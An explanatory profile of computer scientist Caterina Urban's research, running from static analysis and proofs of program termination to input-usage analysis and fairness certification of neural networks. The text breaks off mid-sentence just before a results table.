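# Caterina Urban: from proving program termination to verifying machine learning

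## Career, present role and the theory behind the work

Caterina Urban is a computer scientist in Paris. She holds a research post at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and works in the computer science department of the École Normale Supérieure (ENS). Her field is static analysis, which computes facts about all possible runs of a program from its code, without running it. Her early research was on proving that programs eventually finish. She has since applied the same mathematics to machine learning, where her work includes a method for proving that a neural network's decisions do not depend on a sensitive trait such as a person's age.

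Most research on static analysis has gone into showing that software never crashes or has similar errors. In *Analyses statiques pour les propriétés, les programmes et le public de demain*, her 2025 career summary, Urban calls that focus justified for safety-critical software but too narrow for what people now need. She wants analyses that prove subtler requirements, handle other kinds of programs, and can be used by people without training in the field. These three aims correspond to the terms in the English title, *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (2025).

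Urban was born in Udine, Italy, in 1987 and took her bachelor's and master's degrees at the city's university between 2006 and 2011. These dates come from the timeline in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (2025), her lectures at a summer school in Oregon. After her master's, she moved to ENS in Paris for a doctorate supervised by Antoine Miné and Radhia Cousot. Cousot and her husband, Patrick, had invented abstract interpretation, the mathematical theory of approximating program behaviour so that a computer can work it out, and nearly everything Urban has done since is based on it. Radhia Cousot died before the defence, which took place on 9 July 2015 with Patrick Cousot on the jury. The title page of *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Functional Temporal Properties of Programs* (2015) marks Radhia Cousot's name with a dagger,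 and Urban dedicated the thesis to her as the person "who trusted me with this work and changed my life".

The thesis, on proving termination and related properties, won an *accessit* (a runner-up's distinction) in the 2015 Gilles Kahn prize for doctoral theses. The distinction appears at the top of *Analyse statique par interprétation abstraite de propriétés temporelles des programmes* (2016), Urban's summary of the thesis for *1024*, the bulletin of the French computing society.

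In 2015 she also interned at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich until 2019. There she began to study how programs use their input data. Inria hired her in 2019. Urban writes that she declines invitations to speak only for logistical reasons, so her *Invited Talks* list is a fair record of her interests. Almost every title until early 2017 is about termination. Input data first appears that September, the fairness of neural networks in May 2020, and the explanation of their outputs in 2023. In June 2025 she gave two more talks on termination.

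### Present role

The staff directory of the ENS computer science department, DI ENS, lists Urban as a *chargée de recherche*, a permanent research post one step below *directeur de recherche*. Some entries are out of date, including one that lists Denis Mazzucato as a doctoral student, although Urban described him in 2025 as a recent graduate. The directory might therefore not show a recent promotion for Urban.

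In 2025 she presented her habilitation, the French qualification to direct research, which a scholar earns by defending a body of work before a jury. The École normale supérieure's *Avis de soutenance HDR* (2025) gave the date of the defence as Wednesday 30 September, though that day was a Tuesday. Sandrine Blazy of the University of Rennes presided over a jury of ten. Matthieu Martel, David Naumann and Corina Păsăreanu reviewed the manuscript. Patrick Cousot and Miné, who had both been at her doctoral defence ten years earlier, sat on the jury again. João Marques-Silva, whose work on logical explanations of machine learning Urban cites, was also a member, which gives some idea of how much her research had changed since her doctorate.

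Her largest responsibility is SAIF, a French national project on safe AI through formal methods. Formal methods, which include static analysis, are techniques for mathematically proving properties of software. The national AI research programme funds the project under the France 2030 investment plan. *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023), the slides for the project's kick-off meeting on 23 November, lists Urban as coordinator alongside Zakaria Chihani, and seven member teams from Paris, Bordeaux, Rennes and the Saclay area.

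She also helps run journals and conferences in her field. Since 2023 she has been an associate editor of *TOPLAS*, a leading journal on programming languages. She has sat on the executive board of ETAPS, a large European group of software conferences, since 2019, and she started its doctoral dissertation award, which she has chaired since 2020. In 2022 she co-chaired the Static Analysis Symposium, a specialist conference, where she also presented the Radhia Cousot Award, according to her profile on a conference website, *Caterina Urban*.

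Her team at Inria and ENS is ANTIQUE, short for *ANalyse staTIQUE*. In RNSR, France's national registry of research units, *ANTIQUE Analyse Statique par Interprétation Abstraite* (2024) lists the team as a closed unit, founded in 2014 and headed by Xavier Rival until 31 December 2024. Rival, who now directs the ENS computer science department, gives matching years on his own site. But the team still works under that name. Jérôme Feret, a senior researcher at Inria, describes himself as head of the Antique project team on a page he updated in May 2026 or later, and Urban appears under "ANTIQUE, Inria Paris" in SAIF's (2026) participant list for its April meeting. The registry's staff probably closed the file when Rival's term ended and Feret took over, but neither man explains the closure.

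### Why no program can check every program

On 4 June 1996 an integer overflow caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, at a cost of more than $370 million. A number had grown too large for the space the programmers had set aside for it. Nobody will ever build a tool that takes any program and any requirement, such as "no number ever overflows", and always returns a correct yes or no, although such a tool would be very useful.

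The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. The argument is short. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Use it to write a new program, D, which takes the text of any program P and runs the checker on the question whether P finishes when its input is P's own text. D then does the opposite of the verdict: if the verdict is "finishes", D loops forever, and if the verdict is "runs forever", D stops at once. Now feed D its own text. Whichever verdict the checker gives about D, D's behaviour makes it false. So the perfect checker cannot exist. (In an appendix to her thesis, Urban gives the proof in a version by the linguist Geoffrey K. Pullum.)

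Crashes are no easier to predict than endless loops. Adding a last line that divides by zero to a program that contains no division creates a new program that divides by zero exactly when the old one finishes. A perfect detector of divisions by zero would therefore also settle Turing's question of whether a program finishes, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every question about what programs compute, except those whose answer is the same for all programs.

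Testing avoids the theorem by not attempting a proof. A tester runs the program on some inputs and watches what happens, but a single 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries. Formal methods can provide proofs, but they have other limitations. In deductive verification, a person helps to construct the proof. In model checking, the tool explores a finite model of the program, which someone has to get right. Static analysis is fully automatic and works on the code itself, but it sometimes returns no verdict.

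### Approximating on the safe side

Urban introduces the idea to students with a shopping basket. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, which makes $75.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives an easier sum, 10 + 40 + 30 + 10 = $90. A shopper with $100 certainly has enough, because the true total can't be higher than the rounded one. For a shopper with only $80, the rounded total is a warning that the basket may be too expensive. Here the true total is within budget and the warning is due only to the rounding, so specialists call it a false alarm.

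The "yes" is trustworthy because the shopper rounds up. Rounding to the *nearest* ten would have given a total of 10 + 40 + 20 + 0 = $70, and someone with $72 would have wrongly concluded that they had enough. An analysis is sound if its "yes" is always right, so rounding up is sound but rounding to the nearest ten is not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returns "unknown" for every program is sound but useless. The hard part is to return "unknown" as rarely as possible while staying sound.

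The analysis approximates the set of all possible runs of a program. It computes a larger set (an over-approximation) that includes every real run and perhaps some that can never happen. If no run in the larger set breaks the requirement, no real run does. Otherwise, the tool returns "unknown" with a warning, and a person has to find out whether the offending run is real.

A common way of describing the larger set is to keep only a range of values for each variable. Take a program whose input x is a whole number from 0 to 3:

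```
y := x * x + 1
z := 100 / y
```

To check whether the second line can divide by zero, the analysis multiplies the range [0, 3] by itself to get [0, 9], then adds 1 to get [1, 10]. Zero is not in that range, so this single calculation shows that the division is safe for every permitted input.

If x now ranges from −3 to 3, the analysis multiplies the two ranges by taking the smallest and largest products of their endpoints, which are −9 and 9. After adding 1, the range for y is [−8, 10]. This range contains zero, so the analysis issues a warning. The warning is false, because a square is never negative and y can only be 1, 2, 5 or 10. The analysis didn't use the fact that both factors are the same number, so it allowed for −3 times 3. If the first line used `x * x - 4` instead, the same kind of warning would be correct, since y is zero when x = 2, but nobody could tell the two cases apart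 from the warning alone.

The theory uses two functions to make the link between ranges and actual values exact. The function α turns a set of numbers X into the range [min X, max X], and γ turns a range [a, b] back into the set of all whole numbers from a to b. The range α(X) lies inside [a, b] exactly when X is a subset of γ([a, b]), so α always gives the tightest range that is still safe. For the values 1, 2, 5 and 10, that range is [1, 10], which does not contain zero. Ranges can therefore express the fact that would have prevented the false alarm, but the analysis lost it by working one operation at a time.

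One remedy is to split the input at zero and analyse the two halves separately. Each half gives [1, 10] for y, so the false alarm disappears, but splitting each of twenty variables in two produces over a million combinations. Another remedy is to change the abstract domain, the kind of approximate description that the analysis uses. Ranges are the simplest common domain. Octagons can also bound the sum or difference of two variables, and polyhedra allow any set of linear inequalities. These richer domains capture connections between variables, but they generally take more computing.

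One can measure how much precision a richer domain adds. In 2023 Marco Campion, Urban and two colleagues proposed a general way to measure an analysis's imprecision. Urban illustrates it with a loop in which x counts from 0 to 10 while y climbs to 5 and comes back down. She draws a rectangle around the values that each analysis allows and compares it with the rectangle around the best possible convex description. The rectangle is 60 per cent too large with octagons and 20 per cent too large with polyhedra. These figures are for a single toy program and would be different for another.

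Careful choice of domains has eliminated false alarms on some industrial code. Astrée, an analyser that Rival worked on, proved the absence of run-time errors in the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 and A380 with no false alarms, as Urban recounts in her thesis. Its designers had fitted the abstractions to one family of programs, embedded control code in C, so there is no reason to expect the same result on a data scientist's Python script.

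Loops need one more device. Urban's lectures use a program that divides a by b through repeated subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r >= b do
    r := r - b
    q := q + 1
done
```

Both inputs can be any whole number from zero up. Before the loop, the range of q is [0, 0]. After one iteration it is [0, 1], then [0, 2], and an analysis that continued this way would never end. Instead, when the upper bound grows, the analysis extrapolates to [0, ∞), checks that another iteration adds nothing new, and stops. This extrapolation is called widening. It loses information, but the result is sound and proves that q is never negative.

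It does not prove whether the loop ends. If b is zero, each iteration subtracts nothing from r, so the condition stays true and the program runs forever while q keeps increasing within its range.

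## Proving that programs terminate

When b is zero, the division program never terminates, but no single step is wrong, so a search for errors such as overflows will not find the problem.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties of programs from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a division by zero, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and termination is the best-known example. A finite run can reveal a division by zero, but only an infinite run can disprove termination, because a program that has been running for an hour might still stop in the next second. For that reason, as Urban tells her students, testing cannot verify liveness.

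In her thesis, Urban mentions two failures caused by code that did not terminate, a bug in Microsoft's Zune music player and an outage of its Azure storage service. She also reports a serious objection to her own subject. Flight software has to react within a fixed time, so a proof that it "eventually" reacts is of little use, and a deadline is a safety property, because one late reaction in a finite run violates it. She answers that deadlines are cumbersome to specify and verify, that liveness is a convenient approximation, and that one can convert the step counts from a liveness proof back into real time. Researchers at NASA Ames were already using part of her theory in this way on avionics software.

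### Counting down to the end

The usual proof of termination goes back to Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967. It needs a ranking function, which gives each state of the program (its position in the code and the values of its variables) a number that falls with every step. A whole number that starts at 7 and cannot go below zero can fall at most seven times, so the program must stop. In the division program with b at least 1, the variable r is nearly a ranking function because it drops by at least 1 in each iteration and never becomes negative.

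The hard part is finding such a function automatically. Cousot and Cousot (2012) proved that every program has a most precise ranking function, and that one can derive it from the set of all runs by abstract interpretation. Urban built her thesis on this result. The function f follows from a rule that works backwards from the end of the program:

- If the program has stopped in state s, then f(s) = 0.
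- If every state that can come directly after s already has a value, then f(s) is the largest of those values plus 1.
- Otherwise s has no value.

The word "every" matters when the next state depends on chance or outside input, since the program must finish whatever happens. f has a value at exactly the states from which the program must finish. No tool can compute this set for all programs, because that would solve Turing's problem. Urban's analysis therefore approximates f. The approximation may leave out some states from which the program finishes, and its step counts may be too high, but it never includes a state from which the program could run forever.

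Take this loop, where x is a whole number:

```
while x != 0 do
    x := x - 1
done
```

Each test and each assignment counts as one step. If x is 0, a single test ends the loop, so the value is 1. If x is 1, the program tests, subtracts and tests again, so the value is 3. If x is 2, the value is 5. Each backward pass through the loop adds one more starting value of x, and the passes would go on forever.

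Widening, the extrapolation that made the range analysis stop, solves this problem too. The analysis can extrapolate the values 1, 3 and 5 to the line 2x + 1 for all larger x, then test that line with another pass. The program takes two steps to get from any x ≥ 1 to x − 1, so the new value is 2(x − 1) + 1 + 2, which equals 2x + 1 and confirms the extrapolation. Negative numbers never get a value, because the program goes from −1 to −2 to −3 and never reaches zero. The analysis can therefore return x ≥ 0 as a condition under which the loop finishes within 2x + 1 steps. For any other x, the answer is "unknown".

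### Letting the analysis guess wrong

Widening may make a range too large, but must never make it too small. Urban dropped this safety requirement for ranking functions, and in her habilitation she calls this the main insight that made the work possible. The predicted function "can (temporarily) be wrong", she says in her lectures, because another backward pass will expose the error.

In the same loop, if the guess is 3 steps for every x ≥ 1, the next pass gives 5 for x = 2, and the increase shows that the guess is wrong. If the guess gives a value to −1 but not to −2, the next pass removes the value of −1, because the state that follows it has none. A guess of 10 for all negative numbers also fails. Every negative state then has a successor with a value, so the next pass removes nothing, but it raises the values to 12, and the one after that raises them to 14. Every guess for the negative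 numbers fails, because its values would have to fall forever without going below zero.

A rising value can mean that the bound was too low or that the program never finishes, and one more pass does not show which. The analysis then permanently marks that region as unknown to stop the values from rising forever. It accepts a function only when another pass gives values to the same states and raises none of those values. A bad guess therefore makes the result less precise but not unsound.

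### One function in several pieces

Many programs finish for different reasons on different inputs, so a single formula for the number of steps may not exist. Urban uses this example from earlier research:

```
while x >= 0 do
    x := -2 * x + 10
done
```

Starting from 3, x goes to 4, 2, 6 and −2, which takes nine steps. No linear ranking function exists for this loop, so well-known methods that search for one don't work. Urban's analysis splits the whole numbers into five regions and finds a bound for each: 1 step below zero, 5 steps from 0 to 2, 9 steps at 3, 7 steps at 4 and 5, and 3 steps from 6 upwards. The proof depends on x being a whole number, because if fractions were allowed, x = 10/3 would stay at 10/3 forever.

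The analysis stores the regions in a decision tree. Each branching point tests a linear inequality, and each leaf either contains a linear formula for the number of steps or is marked "unknown". The analysis can find inequalities that appear nowhere in the code. For example, given a loop that runs while r > 0, adds x to r and then subtracts y, it finds that the program finishes within 3r + 1 steps if x < y.

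Whole numbers are not always enough to bound how many steps a program has left. A program that sets x to a random whole number and then counts down while x is greater than 1 always finishes, but no fixed number bounds the steps from its first line. Urban handles such programs with ordinals, Georg Cantor's extension of the counting numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number. Any value that decreases from ω becomes a whole number, which can then decrease only finitely many times. A value of ω at the first line therefore proves that the program finishes, but doesn't give a limit on the number of steps.

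### FuncTion and its rivals

Urban implemented the method in FuncTion, an open-source analyser for a subset of C. For her thesis, she tested it on 288 terminating programs from the 2015 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) and compared it with the three other tools in the termination category.

| Tool | Programs proved | Share of 288 | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
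| AProVE | 256 | 89% | 15.9 s |
| HIPTnT+ | 246 | 85% | 1.2 s |
| Ultimate | 226 | 78% | 15.3 s |
| FuncTion | 200 | 69% | 1.5 s |

FuncTion proved termination for the fewest programs. It was about ten times as fast as AProVE and Ultimate, even though Urban ran it on a slower computer than the competition machines that produced the other tools' times. It did worst on 127 programs from the research literature, where it proved 72 and HIPTnT+ proved 115. It also had little support for arrays and pointers. However, it proved 22 of the 42 programs that HIPTnT+ could not, so the tools were partly complementary.

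FuncTion's most distinctive ability is finding conditions, such as x < y, under which a program terminates. The competition gave no credit for this because all 288 programs terminate on every input. Still, a user who only wants a proof that a program always terminates would have done better with AProVE.

An earlier version of FuncTion had proved that only 175 of the programs terminate. The tool proved the other 25 after Urban and Vijay D'Silva added conflict-driven learning, a technique they borrowed from automated logic solvers. FuncTion treats integers as unbounded, whereas integers in C have a fixed size. On hardware where the smallest number wraps round to the largest, the countdown loop would finish even from −1, after about four billion iterations with 32-bit numbers.

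### Events other than the end

Operating systems and control programs are supposed to run forever, so termination is the wrong requirement for them. In *Liveness Analysis*, her slides for a master's course, Urban (2023) distinguishes guarantee properties, where something good happens at least once, from recurrence properties, where it happens infinitely often. Termination is a guarantee property, while freedom from starvation, meaning that no process waits forever for its turn, is a recurrence property.

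A program from her thesis shows the difference:

```
while x >= 0 do
    x := x + 1
done
while true do
    if x <= 10 then x := x + 1
    else x := -x
done
```

The program never terminates. If x starts between 0 and 3, it equals 3 once and then grows forever in the upper loop. If x starts above 3, it never equals 3. If x starts below zero, the program goes straight to the lower loop, where x climbs to 11, flips to −11 and climbs again, so it equals 3 infinitely often. The property "x is eventually 3" therefore holds for every starting value up to 3, but "x is 3 again and again" holds only for negative ones.

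Ranking functions handle both requirements with small changes. For a guarantee, the backward count starts from the states where the good event happens instead of from the program's end. For recurrence, the analysis must also discard any of these states from which the event might never happen again, and repeat until there are none left to discard.

In 2018 Urban, Samuel Ueltschi and Peter Müller extended the method to computation tree logic (CTL), a notation that Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson invented for requirements about a program's possible futures. In CTL, A means "on every run", E means "on some run", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Earlier tools often handled only programs with finitely many states, or CTL without E. In her habilitation, Urban explains the method with a program that takes and releases a lock, where x = 1 means that the lock is taken:

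```
while random() do
    x := 1
    n := random()
    while n > 0 do
        n := n - 1
    done
    x := 0
done
while true do done
```

The requirement AG(x = 1 → AF(x = 0)) means that on every run, whenever the program holds the lock, it eventually releases it. The analysis starts with the innermost part, AF(x = 0), and builds outwards. At the start of the countdown on n, the function for AF(x = 0) is 0 if x is already 0. If x is not 0, the function is 2 when n ≤ 0, for one test and the release, and 2n + 2 when n > 0.

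On the first line of the program, the function for the whole requirement has a value only if x ≠ 1. This condition is exactly right, because if the program starts with the lock taken and the first random choice is "stop", it enters the endless last loop and never releases the lock.

Urban acknowledges several limitations. The analysis's precision depends heavily on how the widening extrapolates. To prove that *some* run has a property, the analysis also has to approximate in the opposite direction, which can lose a lot of precision when the program contains random assignments. Supporting linear temporal logic, another common notation, would require extending the analysis, because formulas in that logic describe whole runs and the analysis attaches its results to single states.

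### Inputs that an attacker controls

Up to this point Urban had treated every random choice as if an opponent made it. That is the right assumption for a strict proof, but an attacker usually controls only some of a program's variables. In 2024 her doctoral student Naïm Moussaoui Remil, Urban and Miné published an analysis that finds the smallest sets of variables someone must control in order to force a given behaviour. Consider a loop with an error after it:

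```
while y > z do
    y := y - x
done
error
```

An attacker who controls y and z can make y no larger than z, so the program skips the loop. Controlling x alone is also enough, because any positive x eventually brings y down to z. The analysis therefore returns {y, z} and {x}. The listing in the habilitation subtracts z instead of x, which must be a slip, since x would then have no effect. The method covers only numerical programs without pointers, which excludes most of the software that attackers care about. In 2025 Moussaoui Remil was working on an extension to pointers.

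In *Termination Resilience Static Analysis*, Moussaoui Remil and Urban (2026) apply the distinction to programs that hang. They call a program termination resilient if, for every sequence of untrusted inputs, at least one run finishes. If some sequence of these inputs makes every run go on forever, an attacker can use it to block the service.

Their example has two loops. In the first, z starts at 10 and the program subtracts the untrusted input x until z is negative. Any x of zero or less makes the loop hang, so it is vulnerable, and the analysis returns the condition x > 0. In the second, the program itself picks a random c from −2 to 1 and adds it to z while z ≥ x. This loop can also hang, when c is 0 or 1, but no input can force it to, so it counts as resilient.

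To prove resilience, the analysis relaxes the backward rule at trusted choices, where it needs only one next state with a value. Untrusted inputs still need a value for every possible next state. The relaxed rule can give wrong results if the tree leaves out implied conditions. Suppose the program is known to finish if x < 0 and x + y ≥ 0, which together imply y > 0. If the program picks x at random just before this point, both inequalities disappear from the tree, along with the implied condition on y, and the analysis would wrongly conclude that every y is safe. FuncTion therefore has to add such implied conditions to the tree before it processes the random choice.

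For the main experiment, Moussaoui Remil and Urban used 62 short programs that finish on some runs and hang on others. They created 278 test cases by labelling each program's variables as trusted or untrusted in every possible way. A plain termination analysis has to raise an alarm on all 278. The new analysis proved 180 of them (almost 65 per cent) resilient when it used polyhedra, and 139 when it used ranges. The 65 per cent is specific to this benchmark, because the different combinations of trusted and untrusted variables do not occur equally often in real programs.

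They also tested the analysis on programs in which other tools look for endless runs. It dismissed 16 cases that at least one of those tools had flagged, and 58 of its 62 alarms were correct. However, a high share of correct alarms was likely because most of these programs run forever on any input.

Resilience is also a weak guarantee. If all four values of c are equally likely, the resilient loop hangs on half of its runs whenever z starts at x or above. An attacker who can send the same request several times could therefore make it hang without controlling c. Resilience is useful for deciding which alarms to look at first, as Moussaoui Remil and Urban propose, but the remaining alarms are not necessarily harmless.

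Another limit of every tool in this field is that its code can contain bugs even when the method it implements has been proved sound. Urban's 2025 talk *Termination (Resilience) Analysis, and Bugs in Its Implementation* ended with an overview of bugs that she and her colleagues had found by accident while developing the analysis. She said she was "longing for a more principled way" to find them.

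### How wrong is an analysis?

False alarms limit all of these tools, and since 2023 Urban has studied them as a subject in their own right, mostly with Marco Campion, a postdoc in her group. Their framework, which gave the figures of 60 per cent for octagons and 20 per cent for polyhedra, starts from a distance δ between sets of values. The distance must never be negative, must be zero between equal sets, and must not shrink when one set moves further outside another. Let f be what a piece of code really does to a set of values, let f♮ be the analysis's version of it, and let γ(a) again be the set that an approximate description a stands for. The analysis is ε-partially complete if, for every a,

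δ( f(γ(a)), γ(f♮(a)) ) ≤ ε.

For the line `y := x * x + 1` with x from −3 to 3, the tightest range for y is [1, 10], which has length 9, but the analysis returned [−8, 10], which has length 18. If δ is the excess length in per cent, the error is 100. No other range for x gives a larger error, so ε is 100 for this line. The same definition can compare two analyses. In Urban's earlier example, octagons are 33 per cent less precise than polyhedra, since 160 is a third more than 120.

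Such a number depends on the choice of δ and does not explain why one program is harder to analyse than another. Campion, Urban and their colleagues addressed this question in a 2024 paper on monotone programs, whose output only rises or only falls as the input rises. For x from 0 to 3, x² + 1 only rises, so its values at the two endpoints give the exact range. The false alarm appeared for x from −3 to 3, where x² + 1 falls and then rises.

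If a program is monotone, a precise analysis with ranges exists, because checking the endpoints is enough. Urban summarises the result as saying that an analysis of a monotone program will not produce false alarms, which is too strong if it means every analysis. For example, 2x − x equals x, which is monotone, but for an input between 0 and 3, an analysis that works one operation at a time computes [0, 6] − [0, 3] = [−3, 6] instead of [0, 3].

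In 2025 the group was working on a related property, abstract Lipschitz continuity. It requires that small differences between approximate inputs lead only to proportionally small differences between the approximate outputs.

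## From unused input data to fair neural networks

Unlike a program that never finishes, a faulty data-analysis script often gives its user no reason to look for a mistake, because it finishes normally and prints a plausible number. As a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich, Urban began to study one common cause of such errors, scripts that ignore part of their input data. Her definition of unused input data later became her test of whether a neural network is fair.

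The usual example is "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that featured heavily in political debates. It drew on two hundred years of data from 44 countries, but a programming error left out the data from five of them, as Rui Ferreira recounts in the summary of a dissertation on Urban's method. Critics of the paper say it led several countries to adopt austerity policies they didn't need.

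### When a program uses an input

*An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) defines a program as using an input if some value of that input makes an otherwise possible outcome impossible. An outcome is either a final result or the program running forever.

In symbols, let in(σ) be the input values of a run σ and let out(σ) be its outcome. Let in(σ)[i := v] be the same input values, except that input i now has the value v. The program uses i if

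∃ σ, v ∀ σ′ : in(σ′) = in(σ)[i := v] ⇒ out(σ′) ≠ out(σ).

In other words, there is a run whose outcome no run can reach after i alone changes to v.

A short script from the paper is supposed to check whether a student has passed three subjects. Every input is true or false, and a bonus can make up for failing maths or science:

```
english = input()
math = input()
science = input()
bonus = input()
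passing = True
if not english: english = False
if not math: passing = bonus
if not math: passing = bonus
print(passing)
```

The programmer has made two mistakes. The sixth line should set `passing`, not `english`, to false, and the eighth should test `science`, not `math`. The script runs without an error, but a student who fails both English and science still passes if the maths result is good.

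The script prints "False" for a student who failed maths and has no bonus. If `math` alone changes to true, the script can no longer print "False", so it uses `math`. Changing `english` or `science` never affects what it prints, so it uses neither. A programmer who learns that the script ignores two of its four inputs has a good reason to reread the code.

The definition refers to possible outcomes because some programs make random choices. A program that ignores x and prints a random number may print 4 when x is 1 and 9 when x is 2, but every number is possible whatever x is, so the program does not use x. Running forever also counts as an outcome. A program that prints 1 if x is positive and otherwise runs forever does use x, even though it never prints anything but 1.

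The usual way of approximating a program adds runs that can never happen. This is safe when checking whether any run goes wrong, but it can give wrong answers about unused inputs. In the school script, an added run might print "False" for a student who passed maths, and `math` would then seem unused. Urban and Müller therefore group the runs by outcome before approximating them. The resulting analyses may overestimate which inputs a program uses, so any input they report as unused is unused.

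The most precise of these analyses works backwards from the output. In the script, it starts with `passing`, finds that `bonus` can replace it depending on `math`, and marks `bonus` and `math` as possibly used. `english` stays unmarked because the test on it changes only `english` itself, which has no effect on the marked variables. Following variables this way can miss an unused input, as in `y = x - x`, where the analysis would mark `x` although `y` is always 0.

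Urban implemented the analysis in Lyra, an open-source tool for Python programs. She and Müller combined it with an existing way of describing lists and arrays, so it can find unused chunks of data as well as unused variables. Ferreira later reimplemented the analysis for Infer, Facebook's static analyser, and found the input-usage errors in a benchmark from earlier work.

### Leaks, and how much an input matters

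Developers of machine learning models hold back some data to test a model after training. If the test data influence the training, the model's test score is too high, and the model may then fail in real use. This can happen by accident, for example when a script rescales a whole table by its average before splitting it into training and test data. With collaborators at Microsoft Research, Urban extended her definition to tables and built an analysis that proves the training and test data are independent.

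An input can also have too much influence on a program's result. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper had this problem too, because it mishandled the figure for Norway's growth in 1964. Urban's doctoral student Denis Mazzucato worked on measuring an input's influence. *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) gives the example of a landing alarm that calculates a risk from 0 to 3. Its inputs are the aircraft's speed (1, 2 or 3) and its angle to the runway (1 if good, −4 if bad). The risk is always 3 if the angle is bad, but ranges from 0 to 2 depending on the speed if the angle is good.

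Changing only the speed can produce three different results, while changing only the angle can produce two, so speed matters more by that count. But the angle can raise the risk by 3 points, and the speed only by 2. Both measures are reasonable, and the user has to choose one. The analysis then computes an upper limit on an input's influence.

Another measure is how much an input can change the number of loop iterations. If a secret key affects this number, an attacker may be able to learn something about the key by timing the program. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban used the measure to prove that s2n-bignum, a cryptographic library from Amazon Web Services, is immune to such timing attacks. They presented the work in October 2024, according to Inria's *Publications* (2025). A proof about loop iterations does not cover hardware delays, such as those from memory caches.

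### From unused to fair

A trained neural network that classifies its inputs is also a program, but it makes no random choices and always finishes. Each input therefore has exactly one outcome, and the definition becomes simpler. The network is biased with respect to an input i if

∃ σ, σ′ : in(σ) and in(σ′) differ only in i, and out(σ) ≠ out(σ′).

If no such pair exists, the network has dependency fairness. An unused input is a sign of a mistake in a data script, but for a neural network the goal of the analysis is to prove that an input is unused, such as an applicant's age in a bank's network.

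Urban developed a method for this with Maria Christakis, Valentin Wüstholz and Fuyuan Zhang, and they presented it at a programming-languages conference in 2020. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with a tiny network for credit decisions, which Urban uses again in her habilitation. The network's two inputs are the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. Its two outputs stand for "approve" and "deny", and the larger one determines the decision.

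Four hidden neurons, arranged in two layers, connect the inputs to the outputs. Each takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. One of the neurons computes −0.31 × amount + 0.99 × age − 0.63, so it is active for the oldest applicants and inactive for the youngest, whatever amount they request.

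For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which is 16 for four neurons and over a million for twenty.

A simple method would go through all of them. It would work backwards from each output to find the inputs that lead to it, then remove the age from those inputs and check whether different outputs share any. Suppose a network denies requests for more than 10,000 from people over 60 and approves all others. Without the ages, the denials cover every amount over 10,000 and the approvals cover all amounts. The overlap shows that two people who ask for the same amount over 10,000 can get different answers because of their ages.

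### Splitting the input space

To avoid going through every pattern, Urban and her colleagues first run a forward analysis that takes little computation, for example one with ranges. It finds the neurons that are always active or always inactive in a given part of the input space. The user sets two limits. In the credit example, a part may have at most two undecided neurons, and the analysis may not cut it into pieces narrower than 0.25.

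Over the whole input space, all four neurons are undecided, so the analysis cuts the range of amounts in half. It never cuts along the age, because each part has to contain applicants of every age. The lower half, with amounts from 0 to 0.5, is now within the limit, but the upper half is not, so the analysis cuts it again at 0.75. The part from 0.5 to 0.75 is within the limit, but the part from 0.75 to 1 still has too many undecided neurons and is already as narrow as the user allows.

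The same two neurons are always active in both parts below 0.75, so a single backward analysis can handle both. It has to consider only four patterns instead of 16, and it uses a separate polyhedron for each pattern to avoid losing precision. The groups of parts are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers.

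The network is fair for amounts below 0.5. At an amount of 0.75, it approves applicants whose scaled age is below 0.51 and denies everyone older. Urban reports in her habilitation that the network is biased from 0.53 to the top of the scale, or 47 per cent of the input space. The original paper gives only 21 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.75, because it excluded the top quarter from the backward analysis and drew no conclusion about it. A percentage of bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the input space the analysis covered.

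The 47 per cent is the share of the input space in which age *can* change the decision, assuming all inputs are equally likely. The share of applicants treated unfairly may be different, because if most people ask for small loans, the bias affects less than 47 per cent of them.

### What the experiments found

A tool called Libra implements this method. To test whether it could find known bias, Urban and colleagues made German credit data perfectly fair by copying people's records and changing only the sensitive feature. In a second version of the data, they gave bad credit scores to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000. On each version, they trained eight networks, each with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

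For loans above €1,000, the median network trained on the biased data had age bias in 23.4 per cent of the input space, compared with 6.7 per cent for the fair data. Libra therefore found the planted bias, but even perfectly fair data produced networks that depended on age, which Urban and her colleagues attributed to the training process. Libra covered the whole input space in this experiment. Median times for the larger loans ranged from 5 to 97 minutes, depending on the forward analysis, and the slowest run took almost 17 hours.

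They also used COMPAS, a data set on the risk that offenders will reoffend. Libra found that the risk score depended on the number of previous offences, even in networks trained on the fair version of the data. Few people would call that unfair, since a risk score is supposed to take a person's record into account. Libra detects such dependences, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable. The slowest of these runs took nearly three days.

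A more precise forward analysis can cover much more of the input space. On a network trained on Japanese credit data, plain ranges covered 15 per cent of the space in 8 seconds. With the same limits, DeepPoly, an abstract domain designed for neural networks, covered 70 per cent in just over 3 minutes. When the analysis could cut the space into smaller parts, it covered everything in 17 minutes.

The hardest test was on networks that predict income from US census data. Urban and her colleagues analysed the whole input space and then smaller and smaller groups of people. The smallest group consisted of single white blue-collar workers in the private sector aged 53 or under, who make up 0.009 per cent of the space. These are the results with ranges and symbolic formulas in the forward analysis:

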